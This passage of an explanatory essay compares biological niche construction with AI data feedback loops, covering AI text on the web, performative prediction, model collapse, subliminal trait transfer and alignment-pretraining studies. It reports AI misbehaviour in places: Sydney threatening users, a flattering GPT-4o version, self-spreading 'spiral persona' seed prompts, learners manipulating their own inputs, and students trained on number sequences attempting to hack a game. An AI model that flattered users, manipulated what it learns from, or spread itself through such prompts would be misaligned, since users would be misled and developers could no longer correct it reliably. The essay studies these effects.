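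The example describes the mice's lives well, but a modeller could include habitat choice and caution as further traits that selection acts on. Uller and Helanterä acknowledge that the two-locus model treats construction this way and leaves quasi-independence intact. Much of niche construction theory's own mathematics therefore gives no reason to abandon the assumption of quasi-independence. The simulation by Papale and colleagues comes closer to giving one, because its marks act as a form of inheritance and also give A its advantage, but it contains no organisms or genes.

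Uller and Helanterä conclude that anyone who wants to replace the standard framework must show that dropping quasi-independence leads to more productive research. This is a fairer test than asking for a fact that standard theory cannot explain, since frameworks this flexible can accommodate almost any fact. But it may take decades to see which framework leads to better questions.

The order of events doesn't settle the question either. If beaver dams began by accident, the ponds they created gave selection something to favour. But beavers probably needed selection to become such persistent builders.

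### The dispute since 2024

Recent books are still ambitious but make some of the claims less strongly. In his 2024 book, also called *Niche Construction*, Odling-Smee argues that standard theory fails to describe how organisms contribute to their own and one another's evolution. He wants a more general theory in which organisms and environments evolve together, and he applies it to problems such as global warming.

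In *Evolution Evolving*, Lala, Uller and colleagues (2024) accept that natural selection is central, but argue that biologists also need to understand how organisms develop to explain adaptation and diversity well. This position is much easier to reconcile with standard theory than the claim that niche construction ranks alongside selection.

Reviewers have received the book well. Lewens (2025), in *Development developing*, calls it excellent and finds its case for studying development compelling. His criticisms concern how development contributes to new adaptations and how it relates to selection. Laland and the sceptics were divided on the same two points ten years earlier. Enrico Petracca's review appears more enthusiastic. According to KLI's *Book Review* (2025), the book offers a "critical mass" of arguments and evidence for the extended synthesis.

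Other biologists are not convinced that anything needs replacing. The hosts of the Big Biology podcast episode *Devo-lutionary theory*, which featured two of the book's authors, named Nick Barton and Erik Svensson among those who think population genetics is flexible enough to include these subjects, even if earlier models left them out.

Researchers can use the idea without resolving whether niche construction is an evolutionary process in its own right or a cause of selection. Both sides accept that selection on a lineage depends partly on what that lineage did in the past. *Through Time and Across Traits*, a recent article on human evolution, uses this point to explain how the same problem could return in a more severe form when lineages progressively transform the resources they depend on. Hunters who deplete their prey, for instance, would make hunting harder for their descendants.

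### What would settle the testable part

Experiments could show whether niche construction pushes selection in a consistent direction, but they can't show what "process" ought to mean. The steadier selection that Clark and colleagues found isn't enough to show that niche construction is a process in its own right, because standard theory can predict it too.

A decisive test would compare alterations that selection has shaped with alterations it has not. Researchers could choose many species before knowing the outcome, then measure each constructor's fitness with and without the alteration while leaving the activity unchanged. Schwab and colleagues did something close to this when they moved beetle larvae to fresh dung. The sample would need to include by-products, such as bacterial acids and snail droppings, and learned habits too new for selection to have affected.

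Researchers should also compare each alteration with a baseline change of similar size that organisms didn't cause. Organisms already suit their surroundings to some extent, so a random change is more likely to harm them than to help. The sceptics would expect by-products to benefit organisms no more than the baseline changes do. If by-products reliably benefited them more, past selection for those effects couldn't be the reason, and the claim that organisms systematically suit environments to themselves would have much stronger support. Learned habits would need a separate comparison, because selection may have shaped how animals learn.

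Another test would be to predict, from the way a population alters its surroundings alone, which recipient traits should evolve and in which direction. Researchers could then let some populations alter their surroundings and keep resetting the surroundings of others. Houpt and colleagues found that such evolutionary responses can be repeatable in bacteria, although their prediction about crowding failed. Correct predictions across many unrelated species would show that construction gives evolution a consistent direction, which is what advocates mean by calling it a process. Sceptics could accept that result and still call construction a cause of selection rather than a process in its own right.

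## How AI systems change the data they are later trained on

Feedback between a system and its environment doesn't require genes or organisms. Language models are trained on text, and they now generate a growing share of the text that people publish.

A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers split a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. During training, the model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Developers then refine the model with other data, such as people's ratings of its answers or its scores on tasks that software can check. The parameters normally stay fixed while people use the finished model, but some of what it writes ends up in the data for later models. This is a data feedback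 loop, in which a deployed model changes the data that developers use to retrain it or train its successors.

### How much of the web is machine-written

Published text is the easiest route to measure, because anyone can sample the public web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive from which developers take much of their training text. Detectors of AI text make mistakes, so the researchers estimated the error rates and corrected for them, partly by using pages archived before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) ran a single detector on 490,000 English pages from the same archive and reported the share that the detector flagged.

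Other counts cover only new material. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* describes a study by Imperial College London, Stanford and the Internet Archive, and Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) describes one by the firm Graphite.

| Source | Material | Date | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, any language | August 2026 | 24% |
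| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages published since ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | Over a third |
| The Decoder | New English websites | Mid-2025 | About 35% |
| Axios | New English articles | Early 2025 to March 2026 | About half |

The two figures for all pages are hard to reconcile. Visokay and colleagues found more AI text on English pages than on others, so the study that sampled English pages should have produced the higher figure, but its figure was lower. The studies may differ in how much AI editing they count, and only one corrected for AI text that the detector missed. The growth in AI text is more certain than its current share. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since. Graphite's estimate of the AI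 share of new articles has stayed flat since early 2025, but the share of all pages could still be rising, because new pages are being added to a web that was almost entirely human-written.

The quarter of web pages that contain AI text may also make up a different share of training data, because developers filter what they collect. AI text appeared on 27.5 per cent of pages from the least-linked sites, such as small businesses and personal pages, but on 11.6 per cent of pages from the most-linked ones. A developer that favoured well-linked sites would therefore collect less AI text. Pew Research Center, which published the survey of English pages, adds that Common Crawl probably under-represents sites with paywalls or logins.

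### Other routes to a later model

AI may also change how people write when they aren't using it. *Role Reversals*, in Communications of the ACM, reports concern that chatbots are reshaping people's own words and thoughts. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes had become about twice as common on web pages since 2023, and that the use of words such as "delve" and "testament" had more than doubled. But their sample includes pages that AI wrote, which could account for the whole increase. Unscripted speech would be a better test because it doesn't include text copied from a chatbot.

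A chatbot's behaviour can affect later models that are trained on what people write about it. In 2023 an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened some users and declared its love for a journalist. Transcripts spread widely. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) notes that this pattern entered later training data, and that a few lines of prompting can bring out similar behaviour in Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company. The transcripts are a likely source of that behaviour, although the model could have learned something similar from fiction about unstable computers.

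AI systems also change their later training data through users' choices. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that people influence models by rating answers, since developers use the ratings in training, and by preferring some models to others. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026), the resulting models then shape what people prefer.

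Developers also train models on generated data deliberately. In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes an experiment in which a teacher with a preference for owls generated data unrelated to owls, and a student trained on that data acquired the preference. This didn't happen when the teacher and student came from different starting models. Removing every mention of an unwanted trait from generated data may therefore not be enough to stop the trait from spreading.

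Finally, AI can write the code and the practice tasks that developers use to train later models. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, learns in an environment that supplies the tasks and scores the results. Engineers used to build these environments by hand. *Nex-N1* (2025) presents a system that generates them automatically, and *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) surveys the process from building environments to using them. If a generated environment rewards the wrong behaviour, every model trained in it will tend to learn that behaviour.

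Companies hold most of the records of user feedback, generated training data and training environments, so outsiders can't measure these routes the way they can measure the web.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Researchers had a general theory of such loops before chatbots became popular. In 2020 Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt introduced performative prediction, which is prediction that changes the distribution of the data it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app. If the app tells enough drivers that a country road is the fastest way home from a concert, the road fills up and is no longer the fastest.

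Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that appear once people use that model. Risk(θ, D) is the model's average error on data D. The theory distinguishes two kinds of model:

- A **stable** model has the lowest Risk(θ, D) of any model when D is the data that it produces itself. Retraining on those data gives the same model back.
- An **optimal** model has the lowest Risk(θ, D(θ)), which compares each model's error on the data that it would itself produce.

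Suppose a website predicts the chance θ that a viewer will finish a certain video, and promotes the video more when θ is high, so that the actual chance is 0.3 + 0.5θ. The stable prediction is 0.6, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 is also 0.6, and its average squared error is 0.24. If the site instead predicts 1, then 80 per cent of viewers finish, and the error falls to 0.20, the lowest possible. This prediction is too high, but its error is smaller because it makes viewers more predictable. Retraining on the resulting data would lower the prediction to 0.8, then 0.7, then 0.65, and so on towards 0.6.

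Repeated retraining does not always produce a stable model. The 2020 proof that it does assumes that the model influences the data only weakly, and that small changes in the model have only small effects. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, point out that the second assumption fails whenever people act on a threshold. For example, doctors might treat every patient whose predicted risk is above 50 per cent, and treatment might cut the risk from 80 per cent to 20. If the model predicts 80 per cent, doctors treat everyone, and the new data show a risk of 20 per cent. The retrained model then predicts 20 per cent, doctors treat nobody, and the data show 80 per cent again.

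Farina and Perdomo show how to find a stable mixture of models even in such cases, with far fewer deployments than earlier methods. The developer picks a model at random from the mixture each time, and no single model would have had a lower error on the combined data. However, stability does not guarantee useful predictions. In this example, the mixture could switch at random between predictions just above and just below 50 per cent, which would be right on average but leave half the patients untreated by chance.

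### Retraining when the model's influence is strong

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers what retraining does when a model strongly affects its own data. One of his examples is a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and displays the videos with the highest predictions more prominently. Average watch time is then a f* + b f(t), where f(t) is the model's prediction in round t. The term f* is the part of the outcome that the model does not influence, such as the video's quality, and a is its strength. The model's own influence is b. Developers retrain on the new watch times, usually with a penalty d on large predictions, which is a form of regularisation. The next model is

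f(t + 1) = [a f* + b f(t)]/(1 + d).

With a = 0.2, b = 0.9 and d = 0, a model whose prediction starts at zero next predicts 0.2f*, then 0.38f*, then 0.542f*. The prediction approaches 2f*, and the remaining gap shrinks by a tenth each round. At 2f* the prediction is exactly right, because people watch for 0.2f* + 0.9 × 2f* = 2f*, but nine tenths of that watch time is an effect of the prediction itself.

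If b is 1.2, the predictions grow by more each round, without limit, unless d exceeds 0.2. With d at 0.3, they settle at 2f* again, but people now watch for 2.6f*, so the predictions are too low. With d at 1, they settle at 0.25f*. The penalty changes the size of the predictions but not their order, so the platform still ranks videos by quality. Hardt concludes that repeated retraining will eventually settle on quality even if a click depends 90 per cent on display ranking and 10 per cent on quality.

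That conclusion depends on the model influencing every video equally. Unequal influence, for which Hardt also gives the formula, can reverse the ranking. Suppose quality contributes 0.2 to the watch time of video A and 0.15 to that of video B, but b is 0.8 for A and 0.9 for B. Without a penalty, the predictions settle at 1 for A and 1.5 for B, so the worse video ranks first. On a real platform, some audiences surely follow recommendations more than others do, which could often distort the ranking.

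A company could in principle measure its model's influence by retraining twice and dividing the second change in the prediction by the first. In the case where b is 0.9, the prediction rises by 0.18f* and then by 0.162f*, so the ratio is 0.9. This works only if nothing else that affects watch time changes in the meantime.

Hardt's equation has much the same form as the rule for a constructed resource, R(t) = 0.9R(t − 1) + 0.1p(t). In both, part of the previous value carries over and something new is added. Soil carries over because it lasts, but in the standard theory of performative prediction the environment has no memory. Earlier rounds affect the current one only through the model, which learned from last round's viewers and influences this round's in the same way. If the platform stopped using the model, watch times would return to a f* at once, whereas soil would stay loose for a while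 after the worms had gone.

Unlike the two-locus model, Hardt's equation has no competing variants, so it describes feedback between a model and its environment without natural selection. Each round has one model, which is then replaced by whichever model best fits the latest data.

### Model collapse as environmental damage

Feedback can also degrade the data used to train later models. Model collapse is the loss of accuracy or diversity that occurs when developers repeatedly train generative models on generated data. In the best-known demonstration, published in 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that language models trained on their predecessors' output produced less varied text, and eventually text that no longer resembled the original data.

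Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, explain one source of error with a die. Suppose someone rolls a fair die ten times and then reweights it to match the results. There is a 16 per cent chance that no 2 comes up, in which case the new die will never roll a 2. The chance that at least one of the six numbers disappears in the first round is 73 per cent. Generated text is also a limited sample, so rare words and ideas can drop out in the same way. Xie and Hu list two further sources of error: models too limited to represent the data, and training procedures that fail to find the best fit.

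The die behaves like a small population that loses alleles through drift. Xie and Hu cite a result that when language models are trained only on their own output, a single outcome eventually takes over, and each outcome's chance of doing so equals its original probability. The same rule applies in population genetics to an allele that selection neither favours nor opposes, so the damage, like drift, doesn't require selection.

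#### What real data changes

Hardt's theory also covers language models, but it assumes unlimited data and perfect training, which removes the causes of collapse. Under these assumptions, a model trained only on its own output stays unchanged. If each round includes some real data, the model moves towards the real distribution, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by the share of generated data. With 90 per cent generated data, less than a tenth of the initial distance remains after 22 rounds.

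Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, allow for limited samples, so their result says more about collapse. In each round, developers add new real data and new generated data to everything they have already collected. Wang and colleagues prove that the error after t rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to

t^(−min(p, α)),

or faster. Here α is the share of real data in each addition, and p measures how quickly the model would improve with real data alone. If p is 0.5 and α is 0.25, halving this bound on the error can take 16 times as many rounds. If α is above 0.5, it takes four times as many, the same as with no generated data at all. Their experiments with images and text support the theory.

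Xie and Hu are more pessimistic, writing that even a small proportion of generated data can induce collapse and that researchers generally consider collapse irreversible. But much of the evidence comes from experiments that added no fresh real data. A die that has lost its 2 can regain it as soon as someone adds rolls of the original die. Real data protects models roughly as buffer protected *Paenibacillus* from its own acid. But the protection may be slow. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers kept adding new real text, and the output stayed mostly coherent but still became less diverse.

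A harder problem is that both theories treat real data as independent of the models. Wang and colleagues show that if the real data have a constant bias, the model converges on the biased data rather than the truth. If people adopt a chatbot's phrases or opinions, their own writing will contain them too. Developers could then remove every machine-written page and still train on data that earlier models had influenced.

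Variety among models may help as well. *Data Pollination* (2026) describes experiments in which 320 language models trained on one another's circulating output. Their performance stayed stable or improved, unlike that of a single line of models trained on its own output. The result is encouraging if many different models write for the web, but less so if most of those models come from a few companies and resemble one another.

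#### Collapse without retraining

Chatbots' answers can become less varied even if no model is retrained. Many chatbots search the web and base their answers on the pages they find. Druck and Smith, of Graphite, asked models questions such as who the best streamers on Twitch were. They had the models turn some answers into online articles, then supplied those articles as sources when they asked again. In 79.6 per cent of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. This convergence did not happen without the model's own articles.

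Repeated runs on the Twitch question ended with different lists of streamers, much as drift can fix different alleles in different populations. Chance was one cause, and another was that the models cited their own articles more often than other sources, even after Druck and Smith adjusted for quality. The simulations probably overstate the danger, because only the model published anything new, and in two of the three designs it had to read its own articles.

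#### Has it happened yet?

Text on the web shows signs of losing variety. The Decoder reports that researchers tested six suspected effects of AI text and found evidence for only two, a narrower range of meaning and a more positive tone. These findings describe the text available for training, not how it affects later models.

The leading models show no sign of losing ability. Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, cite an index that combines dozens of tests. Around April 2024, when AI text was already spreading, progress on this index sped up from about 8 points a year to about 15. But such tests mostly measure correctness, so they could fail to detect a loss of variety. The results on real data suggest that semantic collapse isn't inevitable, although *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* calls it "the recursive limit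 of measurement that acts" rather than an engineering accident.

### Is this niche construction?

A few recent papers use the biological term. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) studies which differences in the world a model must track to predict text well. He notes that models now help to shape the world their text describes, because their writing enters training data and their code becomes infrastructure. He calls this a niche-construction problem and warns that later models may accurately represent a world that earlier models partly made. The prediction that settles at 2f* is a simple example, since it matches watch times that it mostly caused. Dalla Riva states that he does not model the loop itself.

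Baciak and colleagues use the term more loosely, for coding agents that reshape the codebases and training infrastructure around them. Their formula for a model's fitness includes the environment, such as a country's regulations, but takes that environment as given. This resembles the view Lewontin rejected, in which organisms adapt to an environment they do not change.

Language models easily pass the first of the three tests for niche construction, because they have significantly changed the text on the web. The second test requires the change to alter selection on some recipient. Changed data alter which parameters fit best, but finding those parameters is closer to learning than to natural selection. Dalla Riva similarly treats training as development and lineages of models as what could evolve. The third test requires a population to evolve in response. Later models do differ because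 of earlier models' text, but training alone could produce that difference.

"Ecological inheritance" fits better than "niche construction" because archived text outlasts the model that wrote it and reaches models from other developers. Performative prediction already describes the feedback with equations that make predictions, so the biological term adds little to that part. The term is more useful for drawing attention to how long the changes last and how they affect other models, which the basic theory of performative prediction leaves out. The equation for a single platform's predictions does not cover a case like Sydney, in which one company's chatbot may have affected the behaviour of another company's model.

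## Does training favour AI systems that change their own data?

A model can alter the data that later models learn from without anything favouring models that do so. If transcripts of threats from Microsoft's chatbot Sydney made another company's model erratic, neither Microsoft nor later versions of the chatbot benefited. Similarly, cyanobacteria added oxygen to the air, although selection never favoured them for the oxygen.

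Altering data is an advantage only if some process selects among models or their parts, and the altered data benefit whatever altered them. AI development has at least three selection processes. Training adjusts a model's parameters towards values that lower error or raise reward. Developers and users choose among finished models. Filters determine which web pages, conversations and generated examples go into the next round of training.

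Ordinary training gives a model no advantage for altering data it will not be scored on. Some other training methods do, at least in small simulations. Choices among models and texts could also favour models that alter their data, but there is no clear case yet of a deployed model spreading because of its effect on training data.

### Who benefits from altered data

Suppose two companies' chatbots have equal numbers of users, and the first chatbot's writing makes the web a better source of training text. If both companies train on the web and both next models attract 10 per cent more users, each company still has half the market. If the first chatbot instead improves only its own company's private records of conversations, only that company's next model attracts 10 per cent more users, and its share rises to 52 per cent.

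Every developer can train models on open web text, so it resembles a shared resource. User logs and generated data mainly benefit the company that holds them, so they are more like a monopolised niche. This comparison is an inference from who can collect which data, and nobody seems to have measured the benefits. Distillation also makes the distinction less clear, because a rival can train on a chatbot's public answers.

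Even data that a company keeps private help its next model rather than the model that produced them. Selection can therefore favour a trait that alters the data only if the next model tends to share that trait.

### Learners that gain by changing their own inputs

A news recommender can become more accurate by predicting its readers better or by making them more predictable. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when learners do the latter. Auto-induced distributional shift, which we can call self-induced data shift, is any change that a learner causes in its own inputs.

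In the first of two very simple tests, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. But whenever it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number becomes zero on the next step. If both numbers normally have variance 1, a guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes 1 from it on the next step. A learner that keeps guessing this way has an average total error of about 1.25, rather than the 2 it would get by always guessing zero.

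The second test is a game that a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the learner's reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. The researchers set up the learner to maximise only its current reward, so it passes the test if it does not cooperate.

Plain training almost always passed both tests. Each adjustment reduced the current error or raised the current reward, and effects on the next step did not influence it.

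The results changed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes the settings that control how they learn, which amounts to selection with reproduction. A learner that has made its own inputs easier scores better in these comparisons, so it leaves more copies. Learners failed more often in larger populations and when the comparisons were more frequent.

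Learners also failed without copying, when a second learning algorithm adjusted the first to maximise its total reward over several steps. They didn't fail when the second algorithm maximised reward over only one step, which suggests that the longer period caused the failures.

Q-learning, a method that estimates the average reward for each action, failed in a different way. In three of five runs of the game, the learner kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time, although no outer process was comparing learners. It usually repeated its last move, so most cooperative moves followed another cooperative move and came with a good reward. The learner attributed this reward to its current move, when its previous move had caused it.

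#### Moving the learners around

Krueger and colleagues tested a remedy called context swapping, which rotates learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that improves its surroundings then leaves the benefit to the next occupant, which competes with it to be copied. Animals that disperse before selection lose the benefit of what they build in much the same way. Swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of plain training, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

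The remedy didn't work in a simulated news service, where showing readers an article always increased their interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw used the service more. Readers therefore changed under every training method, but population-based training changed them faster and shifted their interests further. Among recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate, it also caused more change than plain training at the same accuracy. Krueger and colleagues concluded that such systems need other remedies.

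These learners were tiny by today's standards, and the researchers had designed every environment so that the learners could influence their own data. The experiments show that the choice of training method can determine whether a learner exploits that influence, but not how often commercial systems do so.

#### Flattery pays at once

A chatbot trained on people's ratings can score well by pleasing users. A possible example comes from *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, a forum post drafted partly with AI. It says that OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o in April 2025 although the company's safety team had flagged it as excessively flattering, and that people who tested that version came back more often. This account is second-hand and doesn't separate the effect of flattery from that of the version's other qualities.

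Even if flattery did bring people back, its immediate appeal could explain why training or a company's choices favoured it. Flattery might also change what users later want and how they rate the next model, but that effect could be a by-product, like the loosening of soil by a burrowing earthworm. Krueger and colleagues' tests avoid this ambiguity because the learner does worse at first when it changes the data. A chatbot would provide comparable evidence if it learned behaviour that lowered its ratings at first but raised them later by changing its users.

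### The campaign for GPT-4o

Users can also affect which models survive. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Language Log's *Large Language Pal restored* quotes a news report that the company reversed its decision after 72 hours of "open revolt". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, some of whom had become attached to the model, which was known for its people-pleasing style.

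The protest also affected later models. OpenAI (2026) said that feedback from users who preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. By January 2026 only 0.1 per cent of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, and the company retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February.

This comes closer to niche construction than the Sydney case does. GPT-4o may have changed what its users expected from a chatbot, and those expectations helped to keep it available for another six months and to pass its warmth on to its successors. The change would then have benefited both the model and the trait. But the users may have preferred warm chatbots all along. OpenAI could have checked by comparing the preferences of people who had used GPT-4o heavily with those of similar people who had not.

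Users campaigned for GPT-4o partly because of its warmth, and this selected for warmth. But the users wanted warm replies, and any effect on OpenAI's training data was incidental.

#### Prompts that spread themselves

Some users helped characters from their conversations spread. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes "spiral personas", which appeared mostly in chats with GPT-4o and often claimed to be awakening or sentient. Users posted on these characters' behalf and shared "seed" prompts meant to bring out similar ones. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half worked. According to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, users also compile longer descriptions called "spores", which can carry a persona from GPT-4o to another company's model.

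In this case, people spread a piece of text, the seed, by copying it. A seed whose persona persuades users to repost it will spread further than one whose persona doesn't, so selection can favour seeds for their effect on users. *Persona Parasitology* suggests using the biology of parasites to predict how such personas will change.

A persona doesn't need to plan any of this. In a comment on *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a reader points out that users post the outputs that hold their attention, and that these outputs can then influence later models. That would complete the feedback loop, but the evidence so far concerns personas spreading among users and existing models. It doesn't show that the posts cause later models to produce more of them.

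### Training on text about AI

Text about AI systems might also change how later systems behave. A model is misaligned if it pursues something its developers did not intend, such as avoiding shutdown. "Self-fulfilling misalignment" is the idea that models learn this behaviour from stories and articles about misaligned AI.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most material about AI removed. For two more, they added model-written documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and acted well (for one model) or badly (for the other). They then had each model choose between an aligned and a misaligned option in various situations. The added documents covered the situations in the first column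 of the table but not those in the second.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations in the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40 to 6 per cent is the most informative result, because the model can't have learned those answers from documents about the same situations. Text about misaligned AI had a much smaller effect, which didn't extend to other situations.

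Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training in following instructions and behaving safely. When a prompt asked for helpful, harmless and honest answers, the model trained on aligned documents made misaligned choices 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. The effect of the misaligned documents did not last, and the model trained on them made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text.

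The timing of the misaligned documents mattered, however. When the researchers added them only near the end of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, some models stayed more misaligned after the later training. Each condition had only one training run, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

#### Does the effect reach realistic tasks?

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI tried Tice and colleagues' documents on a larger model, similar in size to its o4-mini. One version was trained on 230,000 documents about aligned AI, another on the same number about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason through mathematics, coding and similar problems, without any safety training.

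On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but their scores were closer together. In most chat tests, the two versions trained on documents scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the version trained without them. In tests where the model acted as an agent, all three had similar average scores. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may simply have made alignment a more prominent topic for the model.

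Anthropic got more encouraging results than OpenAI with different material. It trained Claude on stories about AI systems behaving admirably and on model-written documents about the company's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. The company lists this among the techniques that generalised surprisingly well. The difference from OpenAI's results could be due to the content of the documents, the model or the rest of its training.

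All these studies test only one step in the feedback loop, the effect of text on a later model's behaviour. Experimenters chose or commissioned the text, so the studies don't show that a model's own conduct produces text that makes later models behave the same way. Even if it did, bad behaviour would not necessarily spread, because reports of it give the developer a reason to train it out of the next model.

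#### An accident with Claude

Anthropic has reported a case in which earlier models' outputs affected a later model. It had published about 150,000 transcripts of experiments in which Claude models faced a fictional training process, and the transcripts ended up in the pretraining data of Claude Opus 4. One scenario involved a chicken producer called Jones Foods. An early version of Opus 4 sometimes referred to this company and to instructions to play down animal welfare, even in reply to a simple greeting.

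The published transcripts left out the instructions that explained the fictional setting, so the model learned to fill them in. It did this mostly when a prompt used the transcripts' unusual format or brought up animal welfare. After small follow-up experiments, Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the transcripts had affected the model's behaviour more broadly.

Anthropic then trained Opus 4 to answer the same prompts the way an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, would have. This removed most of the false references. It also began adding machine-readable markers to published transcripts so that developers can exclude the transcripts from training data.

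Earlier models' output had clearly changed a later model, but nothing favoured the change. It served no purpose for the earlier models or the later one, and Anthropic removed most of it after noticing it. Less visibly, the company could also no longer rely on tests based on those experiments to evaluate Opus 4.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers can exclude transcripts they recognise, but traits that leave no obvious sign in the text are harder to filter out. In an experiment that Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a student model acquired a preference for owls by training on lists of numbers generated by a teacher model that had that preference. This happened only when the student and teacher were built from the same starting model.

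The signal seems to lie in small statistical habits. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises evidence that most of the signal comes from a few positions in the text where teachers with different preferences would choose different tokens. Most of the transfer disappears when researchers hide those positions from the student.

Skills and behaviours can spread this way, as well as simple preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student model's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 per cent to as much as 59.8 per cent after it learned from unrelated data. Other students trained only on number sequences tried to hack a game in 58.3 per cent of attempts.

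Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a shared origin isn't necessary but makes a large difference. They trained many student models from Pythia, a small model family, on number sequences. The table gives the share of students that named the teacher's favourite animal more readily than any comparison student did, and the median increase among them.

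| Teacher and student | Share of students affected | Median increase in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect between unrelated models may often be too small to detect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether three animal preferences transferred between two model families, OLMo and Qwen, and found that none did.

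Shared origin therefore works somewhat like relatedness. A model's generated text can pass a trait to another model with the same base while barely affecting one from another company. In Papale and colleagues' simulations, building could spread without reproduction because each unit left a mark that favoured its own type. Generated data can likewise favour the type of model that produced it, particularly when a company trains its next model on data from its current one and both are built on the same base.

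However, this explains how a trait persists, not why it would become more common. If two versions of a model each generate half of the training data and both pass on their traits faithfully, each version's share stays at half. One version's share grows only if developers use more of its data or if student models learn its traits more readily.

### What filters keep

Developers often use models to decide which generated text is good enough for training. A model that preferred its own writing could cause more of it to be kept. *Section 4b* summarises a test from Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, in which researchers compared how Claude models rated a transcript with and without being told that Claude had written it. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, but for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 the two ratings differed by less than 0.2 points out of 10.

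That test concerns a label, but a model might also favour text that resembles its own without knowing who wrote it, as Druck and Smith's results suggest. Anthropic looked for another kind of bias in Opus 4 by asking it to summarise sets drawn from 30 opinion pieces for and against AI. The model mentioned both sides equally often.

If a filter prefers familiar text and keeps 10 per cent more of a certain style, that style becomes more common in the training data once. The increase continues only if the next model writes more in that style and the filter still favours it.

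#### Models that trained on their own successes

Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) deliberately closed this loop in *Survival is the Only Reward*. They gave three copies of a small language model access to simulated computer systems and told them to find and free storage space. They kept the record of a run for training only if the run had gained space, then retrained each copy on its own records. Each copy went through 13 versions.

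The lineage that trained on all its earlier records improved most. In separate tests, the space it took over per run rose about fivefold. Another lineage, which trained on its three best earlier batches, improved for a while, then lost about half of its peak performance in the last two versions. There was only one lineage of each kind, so we can't be sure that the choice of records caused the difference.

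The models also began to write code that failed at the first attempt. In the most successful lineage, the share of first attempts that succeeded fell from 55 per cent in the third version to zero in the sixth. It was still zero in the tenth version, even though 94 per cent of the lineage's code ran by then. Dodgson and colleagues think the models had learned to use the extra attempts to explore.

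A simpler possibility is that failing first spread because it produced more training data. A run without errors left three records, one each for exploring, planning and acting. Each failure led to a request for a correction, which left another record, and every record from a successful run received the same credit. A successful run that left six records would therefore have supplied twice as much training data as one that left three, even if both gained the same space.

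If that explanation is right, the trait did spread through its effect on the data, and the researchers' way of counting records made this possible. They could test the explanation by giving every successful run equal weight, however many records it left. If first attempts still failed, exploration would be the better explanation.

### Objections

#### Models don't reproduce

Population-based training copies learners, and developers routinely start new models from the parameters or outputs of old ones, even though language models don't divide or have offspring. Selection can also act without reproduction, by removing some things and leaving others.

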